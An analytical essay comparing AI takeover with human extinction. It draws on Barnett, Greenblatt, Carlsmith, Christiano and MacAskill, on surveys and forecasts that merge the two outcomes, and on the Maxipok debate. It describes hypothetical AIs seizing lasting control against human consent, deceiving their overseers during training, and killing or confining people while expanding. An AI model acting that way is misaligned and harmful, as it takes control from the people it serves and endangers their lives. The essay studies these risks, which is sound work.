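Suppose a human-led future is worth 100 units, extinction leaves nothing, and the threshold for an existential catastrophe is losing half of the future's value. Then only the takeover that leaves 17.5 units is an existential catastrophe. The range of AIs that people might build is the same in both versions. Carlsmith and Greenblatt have the stronger case if "takeover" means lasting control that people did not consent to, because that definition excludes many of the relaxed handovers that Aschenbrenner has in mind.

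Aschenbrenner is also more pessimistic about humans. He suggests that a society without such an AI might become decadent and never leave the planet. Carlsmith is more hopeful, but grants that enough pessimism of this kind would change how much is at stake. If the AIs' future is worth 30 units, a takeover destroys 70 percent of the value of a human-led future worth 100, but only 25 percent of the value of one worth 40.

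### Barnett's three perspectives and Greenblatt's reply

In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023), Matthew Barnett lists how bad human disempowerment would be among his many disagreements with effective altruists. He has since compared three moral perspectives on AIs that do not share human preferences.

Total utilitarianism aims for the greatest sum of well-being or satisfied preferences, whether or not the beings who have them are human. Barnett argues that, on this view, a takeover would be clearly worse only if the AIs were less likely than humans to be conscious or less inclined to create conscious beings, and he finds neither clearly true. Octopuses and humans probably evolved consciousness separately, which suggests it is not especially rare, and the leading theories of consciousness do not restrict it to biological brains. Few humans are total utilitarians,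 and some common human preferences, such as keeping nature wild, would limit the number of happy beings. AIs that learned from human writing might share many human moral concepts without sharing these preferences. Barnett concludes that making AIs share human preferences could be good, bad or roughly neutral on this view, but he does not claim that AIs would certainly do as well as humans.

Barnett uses the term "human species preservationism" for the view that the survival of the species has special weight, so that human extinction is a disaster even if happy AIs replace us. He rejects this view as a form of discrimination by species and offers a thought experiment with two scenarios. In the first, everyone alives gets another hundred years in a utopia, then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the world. In the second, everyone has two hellish years, dies in pain, and is replaced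 by new humans. He expects most people to prefer the first, although only the second preserves the species. The example shows that people care about more than the species, but not that its survival doesn't matter, since the two scenarios also differ enormously in how much people suffer.

The remaining perspective is concerned with the people alive now, or those who will live in roughly the next century. From this perspective, a takeover that kills them would be terrible, but delaying AI could also deprive them of cures for diseases and longer lives.

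Of the three views, preservationism differs most clearly from the longtermist judgement that cases 3 and 4 are almost equally bad. A strict preservationist should consider case 4 far better than case 3, because in case 4 the AIs keep a few powerless humans and the species survives.

Greenblatt accepts, for the sake of argument, that beings of every kind count, but he objects that Barnett looks for value in the wrong place. He thinks most of it would come from agents who deliberately set out to create good lives, and comparatively little from experiences that happen to accompany economic activity. If people had vast computing resources, those who wanted to create as much value as possible could produce far more of it per unit of computing than a factory or a market would by accident. They might not need much wealth to do so. Greenblatt imagines that 10 percent of people care about this and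 the rest compete for status. The status-seekers might bid for the best land on Earth or the most attractive stars, leaving most of the computing power cheap to buy.

Some invented numbers make his argument more precise. Suppose one unit of resources produces 1 unit of value when the value is incidental, and more than 1 when someone aims for it.

| Value per unit when deliberate | Share humans use deliberately | Share AIs use deliberately | Value of AI future relative to human future |
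|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| 100 | 10% | 2% | 27% |
| 100 | 10% | 20% | 191% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0% | 91% |
| 2 | 10% | 0% | 91% |

In the first row, humans produce 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9 units and the AIs produce 1. A takeover destroys most of the value only if deliberate effort is much more productive than accident and humans would make considerably more of that effort than AIs. Greenblatt's argument supports the claim about productivity well, but the claim about effort less well, because someone who already expects humans to spend almost everything on themselves, as in the fourth row, can accept his reasoning and still think a takeover would destroy little value.

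Barnett makes roughly this reply. He also points out that happiness counts equally whether someone creates it for selfish reasons or for others. AIs that wanted intense happiness for themselves could fill the universe with it. Greenblatt answers that selfish agents would create little value unless they also wanted to create many more agents. About ten billion humans pursuing their own pleasure would use only a tiny part of what was possible. He expects current training methods to produce AIs that want certain outcomes, and doubts that they would want pleasant experiences for themselves.

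He also expects that, after long reflection, thoughtful humans would agree with him more often than AIs would. Two agents might both try to create good experiences but disagree about which are best, and one might achieve only a hundredth as much by his standards with the same computing power. An AI's deliberate efforts therefore belong in the table only as far as they produce what the person judging also values.

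Another participant in the discussion offered a simple model of this point. Suppose there are a million possible value systems, and humanity holds a thousand of them in equal proportion, including yours. Your values then have a weight of one in a thousand under human control, but an expected weight of one in a million under AIs whose values are drawn at random from the same million. Keeping the existing mix is better than drawing a new one because you already know it includes your values.

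The calculation assumes that you value nothing outside your exact value system, which Barnett thinks is much too narrow. He adds that values also change as human generations replace one another, so someone who fears a new mix of values should fear future humans too. The participant replied that future humans would share far more of our background than AIs would. This seems right as a claim about likelihood. But AIs trained on human writing would share some of that background too, so the thousandfold difference is only an illustration.

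The exchange also clarifies Greaves's remark that a non-sentient AI might create large numbers of beings with very good lives. If she is right, a takeover could leave plenty of value even if the AIs are unconscious, or very little even if they are conscious. Whether they are conscious would determine how much value remains only if most of that value lay in their own experiences. If Greenblatt is right about deliberate effort, what the AIs choose to create matters more.

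### Estimates of the value that remains

Barnett and Greenblatt both gave numbers in the discussion under Barnett's 2023 post. On 24 December 2023, Barnett ranked four futures:

| Future | Value, from Barnett's perspective |
|---|---|
| AIs that share human aims, built tomorrow | 100% |
| AIs that share human aims, built in 100 years | 50% |
| AIs that do not share human aims, built in 100 years | 25% |
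| AIs that do not share human aims, built tomorrow | 15% |

Barnett said he had not thought much about the exact figures, and they are not estimates of total well-being over the whole future. When another participant asked why a century's delay would halve the value, Barnett explained that he cares less about humanity as a species than about the people who exist now, their communities and relationships, and their present values. He also cares that sentient life with positive experiences exists. Much of what he values in the present will disappear within a century anyway.

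The 15 percent figure therefore combines the loss to people alive today with the loss to the long-term future. Comparing the two futures that begin in 100 years removes most of the first loss, because nearly everyone alive today will have died by then. In that comparison, the future with AIs that do not share human aims has half the value of the future with AIs that do (25 percent against 50). Both the numbers and the inference are rough, but the result fits Barnett's argument that total utilitarians should not assume a takeover is a disaster. It also makes 15 percent a poor figure to quote as his estimate of the value that would remain in the long run.

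Greenblatt's estimate is closer to what a longtermist wants. He thought that AIs that had taken over might achieve 10 to 30 percent of the value that humans would achieve with the same cosmic resources. He had low confidence in these judgements and had spent perhaps one day on the question. He guessed that the people whose views he would trust had spent less than three years of full-time work on it in total, which he found strange given its importance to longtermists.

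Greenblatt and Barnett also used the word "takeover" differently. Greenblatt meant something like a coup or revolution by AIs, against the law or the normal ways of transferring power, and gave it a chance of about 25 percent. Barnett found the term ambiguous. He thought a takeover was practically inevitable and not inherently bad on some definitions, and bad but not especially likely on others. So part of their disagreement is about which events they are evaluating. If AIs come to run most things with people's continuing consent, the outcome may be good, but Greenblatt's estimate doesn't cover it.

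If a human-led future is worth 100 units and extinction leaves nothing, Greenblatt's range means that a takeover destroys 70 to 90 units, a loss ratio of 0.7 to 0.9. A takeover is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 0.5, but if the threshold is 0.9, even the largest loss in his range only equals it. Barnett's 15 percent, taken at face value, gives a ratio of 0.85, which is above the first threshold and below the second.

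People might also keep part of what they had. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith considers compromises in which humans share power with AIs they cannot remove. He expects such a situation to be dire and possibly unstable, because AIs with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power. Suppose, though, that an arrangement lasted, that people kept 30 percent of all resources, and that the AIs produced 20 percent as much value with their part. The future would be worth

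0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44 units.

That is still a catastrophe if the threshold is one half. But if people kept 40 percent, the result would be 52 units, which would not be a catastrophe. These would be partial takeovers at most, since humans would still control part of the future.

### How a takeover could be worse than extinction

The loss ratios above assume that extinction leaves nothing of value. If a replacement civilisation would have followed extinction, AIs that spread through space would also take the resources that civilisation would have used. Surviving humans would use those resources too, but the value of a human-led future already includes what humans would do with them.

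Let v be the value the AIs would create with these resources, as a share of what humans would create. Let p be the probability that some replacement appears after an extinction without takeover, and r its value relative to a human-led future. The takeover is worse than extinction whenever

v < p × r.

Greenblatt estimated two of these quantities. He said he would be reasonably happy to leave the universe to aliens, who might achieve 50 to 90 percent of the value of human control. In the table, a human-led future is worth 100 units, and the first two rows use the middle of his ranges, 70 percent for aliens and 20 percent for AIs. A new species from Earth is assumed to do as well as aliens, and the 75 percent chance of replacement comes from MacAskill's estimates.

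| Chance of replacement (p) | Value of replacement (r) | Value of AI future (v) | Left after extinction | Left after takeover | Loss ratio of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 52.5 | 20 | 1.68 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 7 | 20 | 0.86 |
| 75% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 15 | 20 | 0.94 |
| 75% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 52.5 | 60 | 0.84 |
| 75% | 0.7 | −0.3 | 52.5 | −30 | 2.74 |

In the first row, a takeover destroys 80 units and extinction destroys 47.5, so the takeover is about two thirds worse even though the AIs create something of value and nobody suffers. With Greenblatt's middle figures, takeover is worse than extinction whenever the chance of replacement is above about 29 percent. With the figures in his ranges that are most favorable to the AIs, 30 percent for AIs and 50 percent for aliens, the threshold is 60 percent.

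Barnett called Greenblatt's preference for aliens bizarre. He argued that AIs learn from human data and that developers will try to make them share human aims, whereas aliens have no connection with humans. The aliens might also have built AIs or redesigned themselves. Greenblatt replied that he was considering only AIs that had taken over, possibly after training that rewarded them for tricking their overseers. He argued that aliens are in a position similar to ours because they also evolved and reached civilisation, and he puts less weight on those of his values that depend on accidents of human evolution.

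If Barnett is right that AIs would do at least as well as aliens, and they would also do at least as well as any new species on Earth, then v is at least as large as r. Since p cannot exceed 1, a takeover could not then be worse than extinction merely because it blocks a replacement. The argument from lost replacements therefore requires both that a replacement is fairly likely and that it would be considerably better than the AIs. It also requires that the AIs spread beyond Earth. AIs that killed everyone and stayed here might prevent a new species from evolving on Earth, but they would leave the rest of space open to aliens.

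The creation of suffering, as in case 6, can make a takeover worse than extinction even when no replacement is possible. An average can hide this danger. Suppose that a takeover usually leaves 20 units but has a probability q of leading to a future worth −100. The expected residual value is

20 × (1 − q) − 100 × q = 20 − 120q,

which falls below zero when q is greater than about 17 percent. If the bad future were worth −1,000, a probability of 2 percent would be enough. Someone who thinks that severe suffering could outweigh a great deal of happiness might then consider takeover worse than an extinction that leaves nothing, although the most likely takeover has positive value.

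AIs could cause such suffering without being cruel. A commenter on Barnett's essay suggested that fear and stress might help intelligent minds do their work, in which case an AI civilisation could contain a great deal of both. The commenter doubted that pain would be as useful, since a mind that understands the consequences of its actions has less need of such a crude motive. A human-led civilisation might rely on the same kinds of workers, and people already keep farm animals in terrible conditions. Suffering therefore makes a takeover worse than a human-led future only if the AIs would cause more of it than humans would.

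### Counting human welfare alone

Economists often compare outcomes by their effects on people. Barnett cites a model by the economist Chad Jones that weighs the benefits of AI to humans against the risk that it kills them. In this model, if every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, people might accept even a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for very fast growth. But they should accept much less risk if the benefit of extra consumption soon levels off, unless AI also lets them live much longer.

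A calculation of this kind does not count anything the AIs build after the last human dies. It therefore gives case 3, in which the AIs create nothing of value, the same long-run loss as a pandemic that kills everyone. The loss is also the same if the AIs create billions of non-human beings, whether those beings are happy or suffer. But if the AIs leave people alive, the loss depends on how those people live.

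## How surveys, forecasts and public statements group the two

Some published figures for the risk from AI cover only extinction, some combine it with disempowerment, and others count deaths regardless of who ends up in control. Anyone comparing two figures needs to know which outcome each one covers.

### The AI Impacts survey

The most quoted figure, 5 percent, comes from an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, about 15 percent of those contacted. Most respondents saw one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

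| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The three wordings differ in the cause and the period, but the outcome is the same. Nobody gave a figure for extinction alone, so it is impossible to tell from the answers how much of the 5 percent is extinction.

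For another question, 2,704 respondents estimated the probabilities of different long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. The median probability of an "extremely bad" effect, with human extinction as the example, was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent. Grace and colleagues suggest that most respondents who gave this answer some probability were thinking of extinction or comparable disempowerment, not something milder. That may be right, but the answer still combines the two outcomes.

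The answers also depend on the wording. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the median for loss of control was twice the median for AI advances in general, and the same was true in a smaller 2022 survey. Different people answered each question, but the gap suggests that mentioning loss of control made the danger seem more likely. Asking about extinction alone might also change the answers.

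Respondents may also have read the word "similarly" in different ways. Some may have counted only disempowerment about as bad as extinction, which leaves out a takeover after which people live well. Others may have thought it described how completely humans lose power, and counted such a takeover too. On the first reading, each respondent had to judge how bad a takeover would be before estimating its probability.

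Grace and colleagues present the results under a heading about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reported the 5 percent as the chance of extinction, without mentioning disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the outcome as extinction or disempowerment, but criticised how the survey framed the question.

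### Later surveys with a joint question

These figures are now three years old. In July 2025 Katja Grace wrote, in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), that results from a 2024 round should be out soon. But in November 2026 *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers for comparison.

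Kauk asked 241 language models the question about future AI advances, word for word. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the human researchers. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably repeat what people have written, including published polls, so they are not independent evidence about the risk. When asked to choose the most likely cause, the models named loss of control over AI in 88 percent of their answers. That does not separate the outcomes either, since an AI that nobody controls might kill people or leave them alive.

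In two other surveys, different groups of respondents gave higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the same question for an audience at Harvard University, whose mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent. The paper attributes the gap from the researchers' 16.2 percent to causes including a self-selected audience, changes to the question and progress in AI since 2023. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent.

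Some of the summit's attendees explained what their estimates covered. One attendee would not call a future disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another put the probability of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. The median therefore combines answers that differ in both probability and interpretation of the question.

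### Forecasts that count deaths

Forecasting tournaments need outcomes that someone could later check, and deaths are easier to check than lost potential. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose organisers published their report in July 2023, participants forecast human extinction caused by AI separately from a smaller AI catastrophe. Extinction meant a human population below 5,000, and catastrophe the death of more than 10 percent of humans within five years.

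The participants included 88 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and about 30 AI experts. The median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among experts. For catastrophe, the medians were 2.13 and 12 percent. In both groups, the median for extinction was at most a quarter of the median for catastrophe.

Neither outcome corresponds to takeover. If AIs killed nearly everyone but kept 10,000 powerless people alive, a version of case 4, the event would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction. A takeover that killed nobody would count as neither. Subtracting the experts' 3 percent from the AI Impacts median of 5 percent does not give a 2 percent probability of disempowerment, because different people gave the two figures, for different periods.

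The tournament's organisers tried a broader definition in a follow-up in April and May 2023, with 11 participants who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. They wanted a definition closer to Ord's, but struggled to find satisfactory criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia or for the destruction of humanity's potential. They settled on extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", defined as either a world economy below 1 trillion dollars a year or a population below 1 million, in either case for at least a million years.

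Ryan Greenblatt objected that this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. He expects AIs in control to run a rapidly growing economy and to keep some humans around, so neither condition for collapse would hold. He proposed a possible test for takeover, which was whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. The organisers welcomed the suggestion but replied that their definition seemed to capture much of the risk that the worried participants saw. The median member of that group gave a 32 percent chance that more than 60 percent of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. A measure based on deaths misses little of the danger for people who expect takeover to involve mass death.

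*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a more recent report from the organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. The survey again measured deaths, using a threshold of more than 10 percent of people within five years. The median expert put the chance that AI causes this by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10 percent if it is rapid. Other reported questions covered cybercrime and the number of large democracies that might become authoritarian, but none covered AI systems gaining lasting control.

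### Forecasters who separate the outcomes

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published separate estimates in 2023, after people misinterpreted numbers he had given on a podcast. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent and the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20 percent. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in that period at 46 percent, a total he divided into four outcomes that do not overlap.

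| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most humans die because of it | 11% |
| AI takeover, and most humans survive it | 11% |
| No AI takeover, but most humans die, for example in a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in another way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

Christiano could have given his "AI risk" as 11, 20, 22 or 46 percent, depending on the exact question. More than half of the 46 percent covers futures in which most people survive. The 20 percent is his estimate that most humans die, but "most" means more than half, so even this figure is not strictly an estimate of extinction. Christiano called the numbers best guesses that change from day to day. He counts every takeover as a ruined future, although he allows that a takeover might not be objectively terrible.

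Greenblatt wrote the notes from Redwood Research that put the chance of extinction, given takeover, at about 25 percent. He thinks it about 85 percent likely that AIs in power would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and about 20 percent likely that a slight motive would not be enough. The chance that such a motive exists and suffices is then

0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68,

or roughly 70 percent. A slight motive might fail because the AIs are too impatient to accept even a short delay, because competing AIs cannot coordinate, or because such a minor priority never gets done. He allows a 30 percent chance that the motive would be much stronger, and some chance that the AIs would not want rapid industrial expansion at all. After these adjustments, he estimates a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including the 15 percent chance of extinction that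 makes up most of his total.

Expected deaths are higher than the chance of extinction. In the 75 percent of takeovers that do not cause extinction, Greenblatt expects about 35 percent of people to die, so the expected share of people killed is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

This is close to Christiano's view that about half of takeovers would kill most people. In Greenblatt's account, the survivors would not necessarily live well. An AI with only a slight motive to spare people might keep them in a shelter while it boils the oceans, or scan their brains and run them as software.

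A commenter argued that a slight preference for human survival would not lead an AI to devote even a tiny share of its resources to it. Someone who greatly prefers peaches to apples buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might slightly prefer an intact Earth to an empty one and still destroy it to gain one more galaxy, even though that galaxy is only a billionth of what it could reach. Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI accepts small losses to keep people alive. He pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth for an extra galaxy. The commenter doubted that AIs trained by trial and error would have such motives. Greenblatt's 85 percent depends heavily on whether they would, and neither of them had evidence that could settle it.

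### Public statements

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023), signed by AI experts and public figures, says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not mention takeover or disempowerment. It also gives no probability, so someone could sign it while thinking extinction unlikely, or while worrying more about a takeover that leaves people alive. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose endorsers include trade unions and religious groups, instead emphasizes keeping humans in charge of AI, which a takeover would prevent even if nobody died.

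Individual researchers often give a "p(doom)", short for probability of doom. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" generally includes extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for calculating its probability. Some people state their own definition. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, for example, gives 2.6 percent for misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone". But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists p(doom) figures as estimates of human extinction and gives the broader definition in a footnote. It lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 50 percent. In September 2026, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he called 10 percent a reasonable estimate for extinction caused by AI. Without knowing the exact question behind each number, nobody can tell whether he had become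 less worried or was talking about a narrower outcome.

Hinton was speaking after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know his probability for "literal extinction", but he saw a number of other ways AI could go badly for humanity. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) included Christiano among the warning's supporters, but quoted him on a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which would not necessarily kill everyone.

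Even figures for extinction alone can be hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Hubinger's estimate alongside one of about 50 percent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who gave no time frame. It also cites an estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI of 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

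Public polls sometimes separate the two outcomes. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. Fifty-three percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. So at least 10 percent thought loss of control was at least somewhat likely but did not think the same of destruction. A September 2026 poll in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* found that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. It is unclear from either poll whether "destroy humanity" meant killing every human or ruining the human future.

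### What a joint figure can show

If someone's probabilities are consistent, their probability of extinction cannot be higher than their probability of extinction or disempowerment. The AI Impacts median of 5 percent for the combined outcome is therefore an upper limit on the median the same respondents would give for extinction alone. It sets no lower limit, since the whole 5 percent could be disempowerment.

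The joint figure also differs from the probability of takeover. It includes extinction without takeover, for instance if people used AI to design a deadly virus, and it may leave out takeovers that a respondent considers less severe than extinction.

Suppose Ana and Ben each put the chance that AI causes human extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment at 10 percent. Assume a human-led future is worth 100 units, extinction is worth 0, and disempowerment is worth 20 and kills nobody.

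| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction | 9% | 1% |
| Probability of disempowerment without extinction | 1% | 9% |
| Joint figure | 10% | 10% |
| Expected deaths, out of 8 billion people | 720 million | 80 million |
| Expected loss of long-run value | 9.8 units | 8.2 units |

Ana expects nine times as many deaths as Ben, but their expected losses of long-run value are fairly close. If disempowerment left 60 units of value instead of 20, it would no longer count as an existential catastrophe under a threshold of half the value lost. Ana's existential risk would then be 9 percent and Ben's 1 percent. Both could still answer 10 percent to the survey question if they read "severe" as describing how much power humans lose.

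New evidence can also change their views without changing the joint figure. Suppose Ana and Ben both think extinction would happen only after a takeover, and research then convinces them that AIs in control would always keep humans alive. Ana's probability of extinction falls from 9 percent to zero and Ben's from 1 percent to zero, but both still report a joint risk of 10 percent.

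## When one category leads to wrong priorities

Ana and Ben gave the same joint figure of 10 percent, although Ana mainly expected extinction and Ben mainly expected disempowerment. Whether that difference should affect what they work on depends on how they set priorities. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which means any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If e is the probability of extinction, t is the probability of a takeover that leaves people alive, and nothing else could go badly enough to count, the quantity to maximise is

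1 − e − t.

Lowering e by one percentage point raises this quantity as much as lowering t by one point. The definition of existential catastrophe doesn't imply that the two outcomes are equally bad, but anyone who combines it with Maxipok has to act as if they were. Maxipok still doesn't require equal budgets for the two risks, because one may be much cheaper to reduce.

### Bostrom's rule and his caveat

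Bostrom proposed Maxipok to compare existential catastrophes with ordinary good causes. If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, the future could contain at least 10^16 lives of normal length. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save, in expectation,

10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives,

or a hundred million. For this purpose it hardly matters whether a takeover would leave nothing or 40 percent of the future's value, since 60 million lives would still outweigh what almost any charity could achieve. The size of each loss starts to matter when someone has to choose between reducing one existential risk and reducing another. Bostrom himself called Maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, and he wrote that there are clearly other moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe.

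Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objected that the size of the future is a reason to care about everything that lastingly affects it, and that an existential catastrophe is only the most extreme example. The United States Constitution still shapes government policy and is hard to change, although its framers could easily have written a different document. Values and institutions might become fixed in a similar way for far longer. Beckstead granted that preventing extinction would do more good than making the future one millionth better, but extinction may be harder to prevent or may already get more attention.

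Bostrom replied by email that weakening a principle makes it more likely to be correct, but that a principle weakened far enough only advises people to do what is best, which is useless. A helpful rule, he wrote, has to reflect what the world is like. He thought his concept was most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad. It would be less useful if many roughly equally plausible futures "vary continuously" in how good they are, because people would then need "a more complicated calculation". He also accepted that reducing the probability of futures with negative value is obviously important, and that the simple concept does not capture every such effect.

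The caveat applies directly to AI takeover, since the futures in cases 3 to 6 differ so widely in value.

### Dichotomy and the world government example

In January 2026, MacAskill and Guive Assadi examined Bostrom's condition in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*. They call it Dichotomy and state it in terms of the difference that intelligent life originating from humans makes to the value of the universe. If Dichotomy is true, this difference will almost certainly fall into one of two clusters, close to zero or very large, and no action can move it outside them.

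Maxipok follows if two further assumptions hold: people can change the probability of the low cluster, and differences in value within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between clusters. The second assumption matters most for comparing extinction with takeover, because it requires the two outcomes to be much closer in value to each other than either is to a good future.

Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short summary of the paper, describes an existential catastrophe as one that makes the future "roughly as bad as human extinction". Under that definition, all existential catastrophes would be about equally bad, so grouping them would cause few mistakes. But anyone who wanted to include AI takeover would first have to estimate how much value it would leave. Case 6, where the AIs create vast suffering, would not fit because it is far worse than extinction.

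The "Strong World Government" example shows how Maxipok can go wrong if Dichotomy is false. In it, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5 percent less valuable. If the future would otherwise be worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 0.99 without the world government and 0.95 with it. Someone who followed Maxipok would create the government and lose 0.04 in expected value.

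To separate the two effects, MacAskill and Assadi compare an action x with a baseline b, in which the person simply wastes the time or money. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The action changes expected value by

(Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb).

They call the part before the plus sign the action's existential impact and the rest its trajectory impact. The world government has an existential impact of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and a trajectory impact of 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05.

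The formula gives a more precise version of Maxipok, which says that in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is nearly the best overall is also nearly the best in existential impact. For instance, an action that achieves 90 percent of the greatest possible overall gain might have to achieve at least 88 percent of the greatest possible existential impact.

### Three defences of Dichotomy

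In his email to Beckstead, Bostrom suggested one reason to expect two clusters: many civilisations that are good enough might gradually approach the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi interpret this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90 percent.

They reply with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the world. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. In a more careful version of the defence, a person's desire for comfort levels off as wealth grows but the desire to do good does not, so immensely rich people would spend almost everything on doing good even if they cared about it only slightly. But some selfish desires don't level off either, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. And people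 who spend their wealth on moral goals may have the wrong goals, such as building endless temples to a favourite god.

Even if this defence worked, it would not clearly place AI takeover in the same cluster as extinction. If some force draws advanced civilisations towards a nearly ideal state, it might draw an AI civilisation there too, and then a takeover would not be a catastrophe. A defender of Maxipok who also fears takeover has to explain why the force would draw human civilisations but not AI ones.

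Dichotomy might also be true because value has an upper limit that is fairly easy to get close to. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people, with nature restored and very little suffering. Few people would trade this for a 99.9 percent chance of extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of something even better. If the limit is low enough, almost every civilisation that survives and avoids disaster gets close to it.

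But the limit on how good a future can be has to be low enough for most futures to approach and still well above what exists today, or there would be little left to gain. A limit also makes the value of present actions depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens have fared, which seems absurd. The most serious difficulty is that badness appears to have no such limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems roughly ten times as bad. About 10^22 star systems are within reach. If the best futures are worth little more than a utopia in one of them, a tiny probability of a hell that fills them all could make human survival bad in expectation.

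If the upper limit is low, the takeover in case 5 might not be a catastrophe, because a civilisation of AIs with much well-being could also come close to the limit. But case 6 would be vastly worse than extinction. This defence therefore gives a reason to distinguish between takeovers, but no general reason to group them with extinction.

The remaining defence is that the best use of resources might create over a thousand times as much value as almost any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi consider this possible and call the product of that best use "valorium". If they are right, any future that does not aim for valorium could be close to worthless by comparison.

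The evidence on how much better experiences could get is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next, but the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus. MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten neutral years. Choosing the ten good years suggests that the best possible experience is not a thousand times better than the best people have now. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided, partly because humans did not evolve to be happy and other minds might be capable of much more happiness.

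Grouping takeover with extinction fits the valorium argument better, because AIs with unrelated goals would probably not produce valorium. But many human-led futures would be in the same low-value cluster. The loss from a takeover would then depend on how much more likely humans were than AIs to seek the best use of resources, and Greenblatt and Barnett disagree about that.

### Divided resources and uncertainty

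MacAskill and Assadi also make two objections that apply whichever defence someone prefers. The first is that different groups may control different parts of space. If groups that produce valorium hold 30 percent of the resources, the future achieves about 30 percent of its possible value, and with 31 percent it achieves about 31. Small changes in who holds power before people settle space could therefore change the value of the future without causing or preventing a catastrophe. The same is true of a partial takeover, in which humans keep some of the resources. The objection is weaker if a vast number of groups divide up space, because their average might then be much the same whatever anyone does now.

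The other objection is that nobody knows which theory of value or which account of the future is right. Averaging a two-cluster distribution with a spread-out one leaves plenty of probability in the middle.

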